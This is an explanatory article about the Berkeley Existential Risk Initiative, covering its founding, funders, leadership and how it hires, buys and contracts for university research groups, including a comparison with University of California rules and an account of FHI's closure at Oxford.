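# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative: administrative support for university research groups and early grantmaking for Jaan Tallinn

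## What BERI is, how it began and whom it served

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that does practical work for university researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. It hires assistants and engineers for them, buys their equipment and software, and pays their contractors, mostly when the university's administration would be slow or unable to do so. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017. Despite its name, BERI is not part of the University of California, Berkeley, or any other university. From late 2017 to 2019, it also made grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who grew rich as a founding engineer of Skype.

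Outsiders have written little about BERI. Issa Rice, who compiled the *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, noted the lack of external coverage and relied mainly on the charity's own blog and reports. Much of the other writing about BERI comes from people who funded it or worked with it.

### Existential risk and the groups that study it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The latter includes outcomes that people survive, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. The usual candidates are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI systems that people cannot control. People in the field often shorten the term to "x-risk".

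Three university groups matter most to BERI's early history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers studied humanity's long-run prospects, including the dangers of advanced AI, until the institute closed in April 2024.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. BERI's largest early donor had therefore already helped to start one of the groups that BERI would later serve. CSER studies extreme risks from sources including biotechnology, AI and environmental damage.

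The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley is the youngest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, started it in 2016 to work out how people can control advanced AI systems and align their behavior with human values.

Groups like these were based at universities partly because their founders already worked there. Russell and Price held chairs, and Bostrom was at Oxford. A university also supplies doctoral students, colleagues in other departments, and credibility with journals and governments that a new charity would need years to earn. Some researchers chose to work outside universities, as at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent nonprofit where Critch was once a research fellow. A research center inside a university, however, is normally not a separate legal entity. The university employs its staff, signs its contracts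 and pays its bills, so a director who has funding still needs the university's administrators to spend it. BERI set out to give such groups another way to handle these tasks.

### The founding and the first grant

BERI became a corporation in February 2017. To start it, Critch asked Nick Beckstead for $50,000. Beckstead managed the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects. The fund was then only weeks old. According to Kerry Vaughan's *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017), it was one of four funds that opened on February 28 for donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Donors gave to a fund, and a manager who knew the area chose the recipients.

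The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, *March 2017* (2017), records a grant to BERI of $14,838.02 on March 21. This was all the money the fund had. The other $35,000 or so came from the EA Giving Group, another source of donors' money, and from a personal donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants.

Beckstead published his reasons for the grant. The basic idea made sense to him because a nonprofit independent of any university could help several organizations at once and move faster than a university would allow. He knew Critch and believed he could make it happen. He expected to have a sense after a year or two of how much BERI had helped, and he liked to support people trying reasonable ideas on those terms. The grant also seemed competitive with his other uses for the money.

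Beckstead's last reason was that he saw himself as a natural first person to ask about a project of this kind, and he thought other potential donors would spend their money fairly wisely anyway. So he "did not check much" whether somebody else would have paid. If another donor had been ready to step in, the grant in effect freed that donor's money for something else.

These are reasons for a modest bet on a person and a plausible idea. Beckstead gave no estimate of how many hours researchers were losing to university administration, and BERI had no results for him to examine. A few months later, BERI conceded in its grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, that it was young and did "not yet have a robust track record".

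According to the same proposal, BERI started with Critch as its volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a handful of contractors. Critch was also a full-time AI safety researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week on management, so the proposal asked for money to hire a part-time deputy who might later replace him. Siviq's *Andrew Critch*, a page that gathers figures from US nonprofits' tax returns, shows him working about eight hours a week for BERI without pay in 2018 and 2019, which fits the one-day limit.

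BERI started with small jobs for CHAI, lending it an event coordinator for a workshop and a web developer for its site. BERI had no such arrangement with FHI yet, but FHI's director of research, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, supported the proposal in writing, saying that Oxford might benefit from BERI's help once the charity had grown. At this stage BERI helped only people working on AI safety, because its leaders had experience in that area, but it left open a move into other existential risks. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy granted BERI the $403,890 it had requested to pay for its core team and its work for CHAI.

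Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) gives a rationale similar to Beckstead's. The grantmaker had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. It valued BERI for the help it could give CHAI, and thought it plausible that other academic institutions would benefit in the same way.

Critch had close ties to CHAI, the first customer. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he later set up with Tallinn's support, he has worked there as a full-time research scientist and still holds a part-time post. He has therefore seen the center's administrative troubles at first hand, but he is not a neutral judge of whether it deserved help. The fund's biography of Critch says he "co-founded" BERI but names no other founder, while Beckstead's report names Critch alone as its creator.

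### Public charities, receiving charities and indirect costs

Much of what BERI can do for a research group follows from its status as a public charity. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charitable nonprofits from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The law divides these nonprofits into private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, and public charities, which have broader support and face lighter rules. Foundations and donor-advised funds can give to a public charity with comparatively little paperwork. BERI has a similar status in the Netherlands, where it is registered with the tax authority as a public benefit organization, according to its *Transparency* page.

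A research group inside a university usually cannot take a grant in its own name, so a donor has to pay a legal body, the receiving charity, on its behalf. This may be the university or another charity, such as BERI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the receiving charity alongside each grant it recommends. In its 2026 round, the fund recommended $19,000 from Tallinn and $310,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, with BERI as the receiving charity for both. In the same round, it recommended a grant for a laboratory at Cornell, with Cornell itself as the receiving charity.

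Which charity receives a grant affects how much of the money reaches the research. Universities and charities commonly keep part of a grant for general administration, and this part is called indirect costs, or overhead. If a university kept 10 percent of a $100,000 grant, the research group would have $90,000 left. Overhead pays for accountants, lawyers and buildings, but a group that waits weeks for a purchase order may still doubt that it is getting good value.

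### Two jobs, of which one remained

Until 2019 BERI provided services to research groups and made grants to other organizations from Tallinn's donations, two activities that had little to do with each other day to day. The grants program opened in September 2017. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand the grantmaking over to others, in a statement that Milan Griffes (2019) shared in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began the same year with about $2 million from Tallinn, received through BERI.

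BERI continued to provide services through standing arrangements with research groups, which it calls collaborations. Each group stays in its university, keeps its university staff and funds, and turns to BERI for tasks BERI can do faster. Sawyer Bernath, who succeeded Critch as director, wrote in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022) that the main purpose was speed and flexibility. He also expected an effect on morale, because researchers often care about tasks that are hard to get done through university channels. He gave the example of hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice. The 2023 tax return, in the copy at Lucido's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, still lists providing free services to university research groups as the charity's main strategy.

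BERI later supported many more groups than the first three. According to *BERI is seeking new collaborators* (2022), the charity provided more than $4 million of administrative and operational support between 2017 and mid-2022 to groups at universities including Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and MIT. In 2026 Elizabeth Cooper, the current executive director, said BERI had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries.

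Both figures are BERI's own. The first is the value of its support over five years, and the second is the number of arrangements it had at one moment, probably including many that are not with universities. BERI's 2026 advertisement for a deputy director describes it as offering operational support and fiscal sponsorship to "university research groups and other projects". Fiscal sponsorship means that a charity holds the money, and often the contracts and staff, of a project that has no charitable status of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list names BERI as the receiving charity for several such projects, including the ILINA Program and the Oxford China Policy Lab. BERI's field has also broadened, as the advertisement mentions biosecurity alongside AI safety.

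### Who has led it

Critch was executive director and chair of the board for about the first three years. Bernath then took over day-to-day management, and Critch stayed on as unpaid president and chair. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, dates the change to 2020. Bernath's biography at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit where he is a board member, lists him as executive director from 2019 to 2024. The tax returns fit 2020 better, since they list Critch as executive director for 2019 but not for 2020. A handover late in 2019 is still possible, because a return covers everyone who held a post at any time in the year.

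Critch was a researcher who spent one day a week running BERI. Bernath, who replaced him as director, had a physics degree and had managed production at an optics company and a robotics firm. He ran BERI as a full-time, paid job. Critch's recorded hours fell from eight a week in 2019 to three in 2020 and one from 2021 on.

Cooper took over from Bernath as executive director in 2024, probably after March. CSER's profile *Elizabeth Cooper*, from a stay as a visiting researcher in Cambridge that began that month, lists Cooper as BERI's deputy director, and Siviq's copy of the 2024 tax return lists both Bernath and Cooper as executive director. Bernath is now operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and remains BERI's secretary and a member of its board.

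In 2026, BERI sought a deputy to become Cooper's long-term successor. The deputy was expected to be able to run the organization alone within one to two years, and the salary was $110,000 to $150,000. Cooper said the job covered what would be five or six roles at a larger organization, including accounting, cross-border compliance, contracts, hiring and direct support of the research groups.

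## Why hiring and buying through a university were slow

BERI's first funders acted on an impression that universities struggle to spend money quickly on practical help. The University of California's rules, which apply to Berkeley and nine other campuses, explain much of the delay. The published versions date from 2019 to 2026, so they are only a rough guide to what CHAI faced in 2017.

### Hiring

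A Berkeley center that wants to hire a software engineer for a few years must follow *PPSM-20* (2025), the University of California's recruitment policy for non-academic staff. The hiring manager must get formal authorization to recruit, then write a job description with minimum qualifications, advertise the job widely, and judge every applicant against the same list of qualifications. Only the chief human resources officer can waive the competition, after consulting the officer responsible for equal opportunity. The main test for a waiver is whether the university's operational needs outweigh its commitment to open recruitment.

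Each part of the university adds its own steps. UCOP Human Resources' *Recruitment Planning* describes the steps at the Office of the President, the university's headquarters. A manager there adapts a standard job template and sends it to a human resources partner, who passes it to the compensation office. That office assigns the job a standard title and pay grade. After another approval, called position control, the partner drafts a posting for the department to approve.

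The job then stays open for at least 14 days, or 21 for managers and senior professionals, and interviews cannot begin before the closing date. A manager who wants a shorter period must ask in writing and cite a circumstance beyond the department's control, such as a fixed deadline.

Academic posts can take longer. UC Santa Cruz's *Hiring staff, students, & faculty* tells departments to allow three to four months for an open search. A department submits its paperwork four weeks before the post opens, which gives two offices ten working days each to handle it. Posts outside the regular professoriate, such as those for researchers and lecturers, must then stay open for 30 days, so nearly two months pass before anyone officially reviews an application.

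The rules that slow hiring are meant to make it fairer. Without them, a professor with a grant might well hire a former student or a colleague's friend. Advertising a job gives strangers a chance, and judging applicants by common criteria makes it harder to reject them because of their race, age or disability. The university also has legal duties as a federal and state contractor, which UCOP Human Resources gives as the reason for the minimum posting period. That period leaves time to attract a qualified and diverse set of applicants. Classifying jobs helps keep pay similar for people who do the same work.

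The University of California normally expects temporary jobs to be filled competitively, but requires it only if the work might exceed 1,000 hours in 12 months, or about six months of full-time work. Bernath's example of a research assistant hired for a month on two days' notice falls far below that limit. If a university cannot hire someone that quickly, the cause is more likely to be local paperwork or slow processing than the requirement to advertise the job.

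It is also harder to try people out through a university. BERI planned to test most new workers on small projects for about two months before offering them anything larger, and expected to go through several people for some roles. At Berkeley, a temporary employee can move into a permanent post without a new search only if the university originally chose them competitively. A center that finds a good engineer through an informal trial must therefore get a waiver or advertise the job, in which case another applicant may turn out to be better qualified.

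### Buying and contracting

Berkeley's published rules for ordinary purchases are milder than the complaints about them suggest. According to UC Berkeley's *Order documentation and bidding guidelines* (2019), an order of up to $10,000 needs no competing quotes if the price is reasonable. Between $10,000 and $100,000, a department spending federal money must get at least three quotes, while one spending other money only has to consider doing so. From $100,000 up, the central purchasing office normally runs a formal competition, as California law requires. Departments may not split an order to stay under a limit. UC Santa Cruz has since raised its threshold for requiring quotes from $10,000 to $15,000, according to its *Launch CruzBuy Archive* (2026).

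A group funded by private donations would therefore rarely have to seek competitive bids for a laptop or a software subscription. But it might still have to wait for the university's purchasing staff to process the order, or find that the university did not deal with the supplier it wanted.

Buying a service takes more paperwork. Berkeley's purchasing office asks for a statement of work, a written proposal from the supplier with prices and dates, a conflict-of-interest form and, where possible, proof of insurance. A supplier without insurance can buy it through a university scheme for about $500 a year. If the supplier is an individual, the department also completes a worksheet to decide whether that person legally counts as an employee. The department gives formal notice if the contract might displace university staff.

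Such contracts are not unusual. *Purchasing*, a page for staff at the Lawrence Hall of Science, Berkeley's public science center, lists web design and technical editing as examples of work for independent contractors. But the paperwork is excessive for a freelancer who will work for only ten hours. In its 2017 proposal, BERI reported that its web developer often answered CHAI's requests the same day, while CHAI was still trying to hire its own contractor through Berkeley. Before that, a student had maintained CHAI's website.

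Here too the forms guard against real abuses. Competing quotes and conflict-of-interest checks make it harder for an employee to steer money to a relative's company. The worksheet protects workers from an employer who might call them contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Insurance pays if the contractor causes an accident. The statement of work can settle who owns the results and how the contractor must protect confidential data. Hiring a contractor who lives abroad brings in a second country's tax and employment law, and a campus office that rarely deals with that country has reason to be slow.

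Like the university, BERI must obey tax and employment law, but it is not bound by the rules that California and the university impose on the university, and it does not have to wait for offices that serve thousands of other people. Sometimes the problem was staff availability rather than rules. CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when Berkeley's staff were not available to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator.

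### Travel and other everyday rules

The journalist Tom Ough reported in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Oxford reproved FHI staff for traveling without risk assessments and for using Gmail instead of Outlook. A risk assessment is a form on which a traveler lists the dangers of a trip and the precautions against them. The form can seem absurd for a conference in Berlin, but a university is also responsible for employees doing fieldwork in war zones, where it is sensible, and tends to use one form for both. The email rule plausibly serves data security, because the university can protect and recover messages only on systems it runs.

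FHI also once bought a SIM card for a guest visiting England and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty of Philosophy ended up paying the monthly charges. The sum must have been trivial, but somebody in the faculty's office had to trace it, and the faculty was displeased.

### FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI belonged to that faculty, and their dispute is the most serious between an existential-risk group and its university. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006, gives the institute's side in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he presents as a partial view. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it was never spent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and its later limits on hiring.

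It took reading and writing 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's administrators jokingly called that amount of work an "Oxford". Sandberg writes that it was also nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic background. FHI wanted to hire many such people. By Ough's account, it had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

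In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, though it sometimes negotiated exceptions. FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organization. Other researchers left as their contracts ended. Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had been offered a philanthropic grant. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

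Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant to stifle FHI. His article is the fullest account by an outsider, though it appeared in a magazine funded by Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's largest donor. It also includes considerable evidence against the institute, much of it from former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who later ran CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's program for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

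Sandberg concedes much of this. FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. In the same report, Bostrom praises FHI's own administrators by contrasting their caliber with that of "typical university administrators". That opinion would not have helped FHI's relations with Oxford if he showed it at the time.

The Future of Humanity Institute's last years went badly for other reasons too. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with a new apology, after learning that a critic was about to release the email. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty decided late that year not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.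 The institute closed on April 16, 2024.

Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and denied any connection with the email. Oxford has not contradicted him. In its own statement, it said only that it regularly reviews how best to organize its research, had decided to close FHI after such a review, and recognized the institute's important contribution to the field. The faculty's chair declined to comment. Oxford has therefore never publicly explained the freeze, and the only evidence that it was hostile is the testimony of the people it hurt. An overstretched office trying to limit its workload might have imposed a similar freeze.

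### Slow procedure and lost consent

A charity like BERI could have eased some of these problems. Kulveit's project needed someone to accept a grant and pay engineers, and an outside charity can do both without adding anyone to the university's payroll. Sending a small grant for supplies or contractors to the charity could also have saved the group its 308 emails. Even under a hiring freeze, a charity may be able to pay for an assistant or an editor who works from home.

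BERI also worked for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, but its support could not replace the university's consent. The faculty controlled the posts that made FHI's researchers members of Oxford, and no outside employer could renew those contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. After the staff had left, the university barred the building's other tenants from using the empty space. BERI had no standing to contest any of this.

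FHI's senior staff therefore considered other kinds of remedy: handing management to a chief executive, moving to one of Oxford's colleges or to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. They did none of these, partly because they valued their link with Oxford. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to argue to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that the institute should have more autonomy, but staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

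The two problems can make each other worse. A group that breaks small rules to save time makes work for its host university, which then becomes less willing to do it favors. BERI might slow this process by taking over awkward jobs from the university, or speed it up if the university came to see BERI as a way around its rules.

### Whether existential-risk groups had it worse

A historian at Berkeley who wants to hire an editor has to fill out the same forms as CHAI, because the university's rules do not single out existential risk. Bernath thought it unlikely that researchers on existential risk faced more hurdles than those working on global poverty or animal welfare.

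The research groups' requests were more unusual. CHAI wanted engineers to turn theoretical algorithms into working software. BERI noted that this work would do little for the career of a young academic, who must publish. FHI wanted computer scientists and biologists inside a philosophy faculty, on contracts of two or three years. University procedures suit posts similar to those filled before. A large physics laboratory also employs engineers and buys unusual equipment, but its department has had decades to adapt.

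Delays also mattered more once FHI had money. Sandberg recalls that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director and took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. A group in that position is limited more by its budget than by slow hiring. By 2018 FHI had more money than it could spend, so every month of delay held up work that a donor had already funded. Most academics never have that much money. They may wait just as long for a contract, but they have no donor who would fund a separate charity to shorten the wait.

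The testimony from BERI's users doesn't show how much each of these things mattered. In a survey BERI ran in January 2022, one user called the university processes it replaced "incredibly painful or impossible". The survey went only to people BERI had helped, so it doesn't show how other academics would have answered. Open Philanthropy later said similarly that BERI's services would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Berkeley's rules support "difficult" better than "impossible", at least for web designers and editors.

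The closest comparison is Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which also studied big questions about how to do good, belonged to the same faculty as FHI, and outlasted it. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. One pair of institutes is weak evidence, but it suggests that a group could work on unusual questions under that faculty's rules if it looked more like an ordinary academic department.

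## How BERI hires, buys and contracts for a research group

To hire an editor or buy a laptop through BERI, a researcher writes to BERI instead of the department's administrator. BERI decides whether it can pay, then signs the contract or places the order in its own name and pays from its own account. The money never enters the university, so the university's purchasing and personnel offices usually have nothing to process. Some things a researcher needs can still come only from the university.

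### From request to payment

According to its 2017 proposal, BERI initially expected groups to come with gaps they already knew about. BERI and the group would discuss whether BERI could fill the gap. The executive director, in consultation with BERI's advisors, would then vet the task for its impact and "replaceability". BERI did not define replaceability, but it presumably meant whether somebody else would do the job if BERI did not.

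A charity with only a handful of tasks can vet each one. BERI later described a looser arrangement on its home page (NetAtlas holds a copy). Once BERI has vetted a group's mission for relevance to its own, it offers to spend money on the group in whatever way the group needs to pursue that mission. BERI was now mainly judging groups rather than tasks, so a request from an approved group for a monitor or a month of editing probably needed little debate about existential risk.

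BERI also needs money that it is allowed to spend on that group. At the end of 2023, donors had restricted $5.4 million of its $6.1 million in net assets to particular purposes, according to its tax return for that year. If a donor has paid for one laboratory's engineer, BERI can't spend the money on another laboratory's workshop, so it may have to refuse a request even with millions in the bank. It wanted more freedom within a single collaboration, and in 2017 it told Open Philanthropy that it would move money between CHAI's roles as needs changed, so that money budgeted for an illustrator could pay for more engineering.

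BERI's core staff, the few people who run the organization, carry out what it has approved. Elizabeth Cooper described this work in *BERI is Hiring*, which she wrote as deputy director. She held check-in calls with the groups, ran hiring rounds, bought things, processed payments and reimbursements, and approved charges on BERI's credit cards.

BERI planned to record every request, its reasons for accepting or refusing, and the hours its contractors worked. It also planned to ask researchers how satisfied they were and to agree with them on other measures, such as the hours BERI saved them or the interruptions it prevented. It offered to share these records confidentially with funders but not with the public, so outsiders can't tell how often it turns down requests. BERI's *Transparency* page does link to audited accounts for each year from 2020 to 2023.

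### Buying and reimbursing

Purchasing is BERI's simplest service. In his 2022 call for applicants, Bernath offered to buy equipment, food and software for research groups and to maintain an Uber account for their travel, all free of charge.

BERI can use its own card to pay for monthly software subscriptions and to buy from suppliers that the university does not support. BERI is the customer, so these suppliers don't have to register with the university. BERI also has an Uber business account, which bills it directly for visiting speakers' rides. Speakers therefore don't have to pay for a taxi, keep the receipt and file a claim, and nobody has to check the claim.

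BERI can reimburse researchers for expenses they have already paid. It needs a receipt and a reason for the expense, partly because of tax law. In the United States, a reimbursement to an employee counts as taxable pay unless the employee shows that the expense was for work, documents it within a reasonable time and returns any excess.

A university that reviews new software usually asks where the supplier stores data and who can read it. If BERI buys the subscription, nobody at the university may ask these questions. That hardly matters for a drawing program, but it could matter for a transcription service that receives recordings of confidential interviews.

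In 2017, BERI hoped that if it raised more than its basic budget, it could stock offices with snacks, book researchers' travel, set up ergonomic desks and pay for courses in mathematics and programming. It modeled this on companies that give staff amenities to make them more productive. BERI also hoped to show researchers that somebody believed in their work.

In 2022, BERI spent most of its money on people. Its tax return for that year shows total spending of $3.43 million, including about $1.02 million in fees for outside services (not counting lawyers and accountants) and $726,000 in ordinary wages. Travel cost $324,000, information technology $145,000 and office expenses $77,000. These figures cover everything BERI did that year, including a few leftover grants.

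### Contractors and embedded staff

BERI can pay a person as a contractor, who sells it a service, or as an employee. Contractors suit short jobs. For example, according to Rice's timeline, BERI commissioned Michael Keenan in December 2017 to adapt an existing tool to convert Google Docs files into Markdown, a simple text format that some blogs require.

BERI could hire a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, as in Bernath's example, only if somebody already had a candidate. Two days is enough time to agree on the tasks and the rate, sign a contract and collect a tax form, but not to advertise the job, interview applicants and compare them. BERI expected to build a network of contractors whom it could move between groups, which would supply some candidates, and the researchers would know others. People whom neither BERI nor the researchers knew had little chance of getting such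 a job, and university hiring rules try to prevent this kind of unfairness.

BERI's first list of contractors for CHAI had six roles, roughly in order of priority. A machine learning engineer came first and an illustrator last. Between them were a generalist for odd jobs such as comparing design firms, an event coordinator, a typesetter for research papers and a programmer to sort out conflicts between software packages. BERI estimated the cost at $241,400 for a year and a half. Few research groups could keep a typesetter busy all year, so BERI hoped to offer the same contractors to other researchers.

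Longer jobs look more like ordinary employment, and BERI does advertise them. It pays the people who do them, whom it calls embedded staff, but they work with a group it supports and have no part in running the charity. In *Research Assistant for AI Standards Development* (2022), BERI sought one or two people to help write guidance on safe practices for companies that develop powerful AI systems, for 20 to 40 hours a week at $30 to $50 an hour. Applicants who reached the interview stage took a written test of one to two hours. BERI has also recruited a full-time engineer to write a software library with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with funding for at least a year. The 2023 return lists two machine learning engineers on BERI's payroll, with base pay of about $171,000 and $141,000.

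Bernath specifically mentions foreign contractors as one of BERI's services. In 2023 BERI reported 33 workers abroad, 28 in Europe and five in East Asia and the Pacific. The tax form counts employees, agents and contractors together. BERI reported spending $249,413 on its programs in Europe for 25 of the workers there, or about $10,000 each, so most of them were probably part-time or on short contracts.

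It is easier for a US charity to hire someone abroad as a contractor than as an employee. A foreign contractor who does all the work outside the United States generally owes no US income tax on the fee, and signs a form to certify foreign status. But the contractor's own country may decide that someone who works full-time for one client is an employee with a right to paid leave and social insurance. BERI faces this risk despite its small size, and its only advantage here over a campus office is that it can decide faster whether to accept the risk.

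### Trying people out on small projects

In 2017, BERI planned two-month trials for both employees and contractors, which it hoped would help it find people who were capable, reliable and communicative. An interview is a poor test of the last two. BERI also wanted to protect the researchers' time. An engineer who joins a large project needs many hours of explanation from its designers, and those hours are wasted if the engineer leaves or turns out to be unsuitable.

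BERI budgeted for several trials per role. If half of the people it tries are good enough, it will need two trials on average to fill a role, which takes four months if they run one after the other. If only a third are good enough, it will need three trials and six months on average, which is no faster than an ordinary university search. The advantages are that someone does useful small jobs in the meantime and that the group chooses based on work it has seen.

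A small charity can do this more easily because a trial commits it to little. BERI does not have to create a post, assign it a pay grade or hold a competition. One person can approve a small contract, and when it ends, BERI need not offer another.

The policy is harder on the workers. A good engineer with a steady job has little reason to give it up for a two-month trial, so BERI may lose candidates who can't take the risk. BERI recognized part of this problem when it told Open Philanthropy that it was difficult to run an organization that depends on people without guaranteeing them funding for at least a year of work. It therefore asked for a year and a half of funding, although its first commitment to each person would be much shorter.

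BERI's newer jobs still include something like the trial. In 2026, BERI advertised for an assistant to Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics laboratory at Princeton, working 10 hours a week for an initial six months. It strongly expected to extend the job if fundraising succeeded.

### Why BERI must be able to refuse

US law does not allow BERI, as a charity, to serve as a professor's bank account outside the university's control. A charity must use its money for charitable purposes, and its directors are responsible for seeing that it does. In a 1968 ruling, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, allowed charities to give money to organizations without charitable status if the charity keeps control and discretion over how the money is used and has records to prove it. Under the same principle, if a donor gives BERI $50,000 on the understanding that a certain professor may spend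 it freely, the IRS can treat the money as a private gift to the professor, in which case the donor loses the tax deduction.

In practice, the professor may request a purchase, but BERI must be free to refuse. A server for experiments or a flight to a conference is easy to justify, and lunch for a workshop is also fine. Dinner for the professor's family is a private expense, as are the extra hotel nights if the professor stays on for a week's holiday. Office snacks are a closer call, but employers commonly provide them and they cost little.

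This also means that BERI cannot rely on vetting the group alone. Even if a laboratory's mission fits BERI's perfectly, a particular purchase may not serve that mission, and BERI has to be able to tell when one doesn't. Approving credit card charges one at a time, as Cooper did, is tedious, but it helps keep the arrangement legal.

The law is strictest about a charity's own insiders. BERI's bylaws contain a conflict-of-interest policy, and its 2023 return confirms that the people covered by the policy must disclose their interests every year. BERI needed such a policy from the start because Critch directed BERI while also working at CHAI. For example, he might end up using a computer that BERI bought for CHAI. He could properly use it for research, but it would be better for someone else to approve the purchase.

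### Employers, supervisors and owners

When BERI hires an employee, it is the legal employer, so it withholds taxes, pays for benefits and is responsible for how it treats the person. Its code of conduct covers both employees and contractors, who can take complaints of harassment to its executive director or an outside mediator. If the accused is a professor, only the university can discipline them, though BERI can move its assistant elsewhere or stop supporting the group.

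Who directs the daily work depends on the position. The assistants for the AI standards project reported to Tony Barrett, a senior policy analyst at BERI, who planned the work with colleagues at Berkeley. The Princeton assistant was to support Fisac's robotics laboratory, and would presumably take instructions from people at Princeton, since BERI is unlikely to know what the laboratory needs from day to day.

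That division of labor creates a legal risk when the worker is a contractor. The more a client controls when and how somebody works, the more likely US law is to treat that person as an employee, whatever the contract calls them. California's default test is particularly strict. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. Many professional services have exemptions. A freelance illustrator with several clients can safely be treated as a contractor, but it is risky to do the same with a programmer who joins a laboratory's meetings every day and has no other client. If BERI misclassifies an employee as a contractor, it may owe back taxes and penalties.

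Ownership of equipment also depends on who bought it. At most universities a professor's computer belongs to the university even if a private donor paid for it. Lehigh University, for example, allows some sponsors to keep title to equipment but never lets individual faculty or staff own what the university has bought. BERI can keep ownership of the equipment it buys. At the end of 2023 it had equipment on its books that had cost $716,504 and was worth $558,739 after depreciation. If a researcher moves to another university, BERI can let them take a computer it owns without asking the old university to release it.

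The university may still want to keep track of the machine. Boston University enters borrowed equipment in its property database if the item cost at least $5,000, will last a year or more and is the university's responsibility. *Chapter 15* of the University of California's property rules uses the same price to separate equipment from supplies. An ordinary laptop costs less than that, and a server for training AI models costs far more. The department also has to agree to provide power, cooling and a network connection for a server.

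Ownership of software and research results is more complicated. Under US copyright law, an employer owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, so BERI initially owns the code its engineers write. A contractor normally keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. BERI therefore needs the right clause in each contract before it can give the code to the group or publish it. Publishing the code under an open license, as BERI planned for some of CHAI's software, avoids most disputes about who may use it.

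A professor can't commit the university to an agreement alone. At the University of California, Riverside, only certain offices may sign contracts for the university, according to the *UCR Contracting Guide* (2021), so a professor who wants to promise BERI's engineer a desk for a year needs one of those offices to sign. Companies that work with universities often bargain over rights to the results. The British government's model contracts, *University and business collaboration agreements*, give a company more rights the more it contributes. BERI has much less reason to bargain because it has no product to sell, though a university may still insist on an agreement if its own staff wrote half of the code.

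Researchers also remain university employees when BERI helps them. If a professor asks BERI to hire a relative, the university's conflict-of-interest rules apply as well as BERI's. If BERI pays the professor directly, the work may count as an outside activity, which universities commonly limit and require staff to report. Free help may also need reporting, because major US funding agencies ask applicants to list outside support for their research, which can include equipment and staff that somebody else pays for. A professor with a federal grant may therefore have to declare an engineer paid by BERI.

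### An invented four-week contract

This example is invented, but its university steps follow Berkeley's published rules for buying services. A research group needs working code for a new algorithm by a conference deadline 30 working days away. It knows a freelance engineer who can do the job in four weeks for $12,000 (160 hours at $75 an hour). The engineer has other clients, sets their own hours and has no liability insurance. A private donor has offered to pay.

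On both routes, the group and the engineer first spend two days agreeing on the work. At the university, the engineer then buys insurance and fills in a conflict-of-interest form while the department checks that the engineer does not legally count as an employee. This takes five days. The department needs two more days to approve the spending, and the purchasing office needs 10 days to review and sign the contract. At BERI, one person checks the request and the budget in a day, and signing the contract and tax form takes another day.

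| | Through the university | Through BERI |
|---|---|---|
| Working days before the job starts | 19 | 4 |
| Job finished on working day | 39 | 24 |
| Approvals | 3 | 1 |
| Engineer's fee | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Insurance | $500 | none |
| Administration | $1,389 | about $680 |
| Total cost | $13,889 | about $12,680 |

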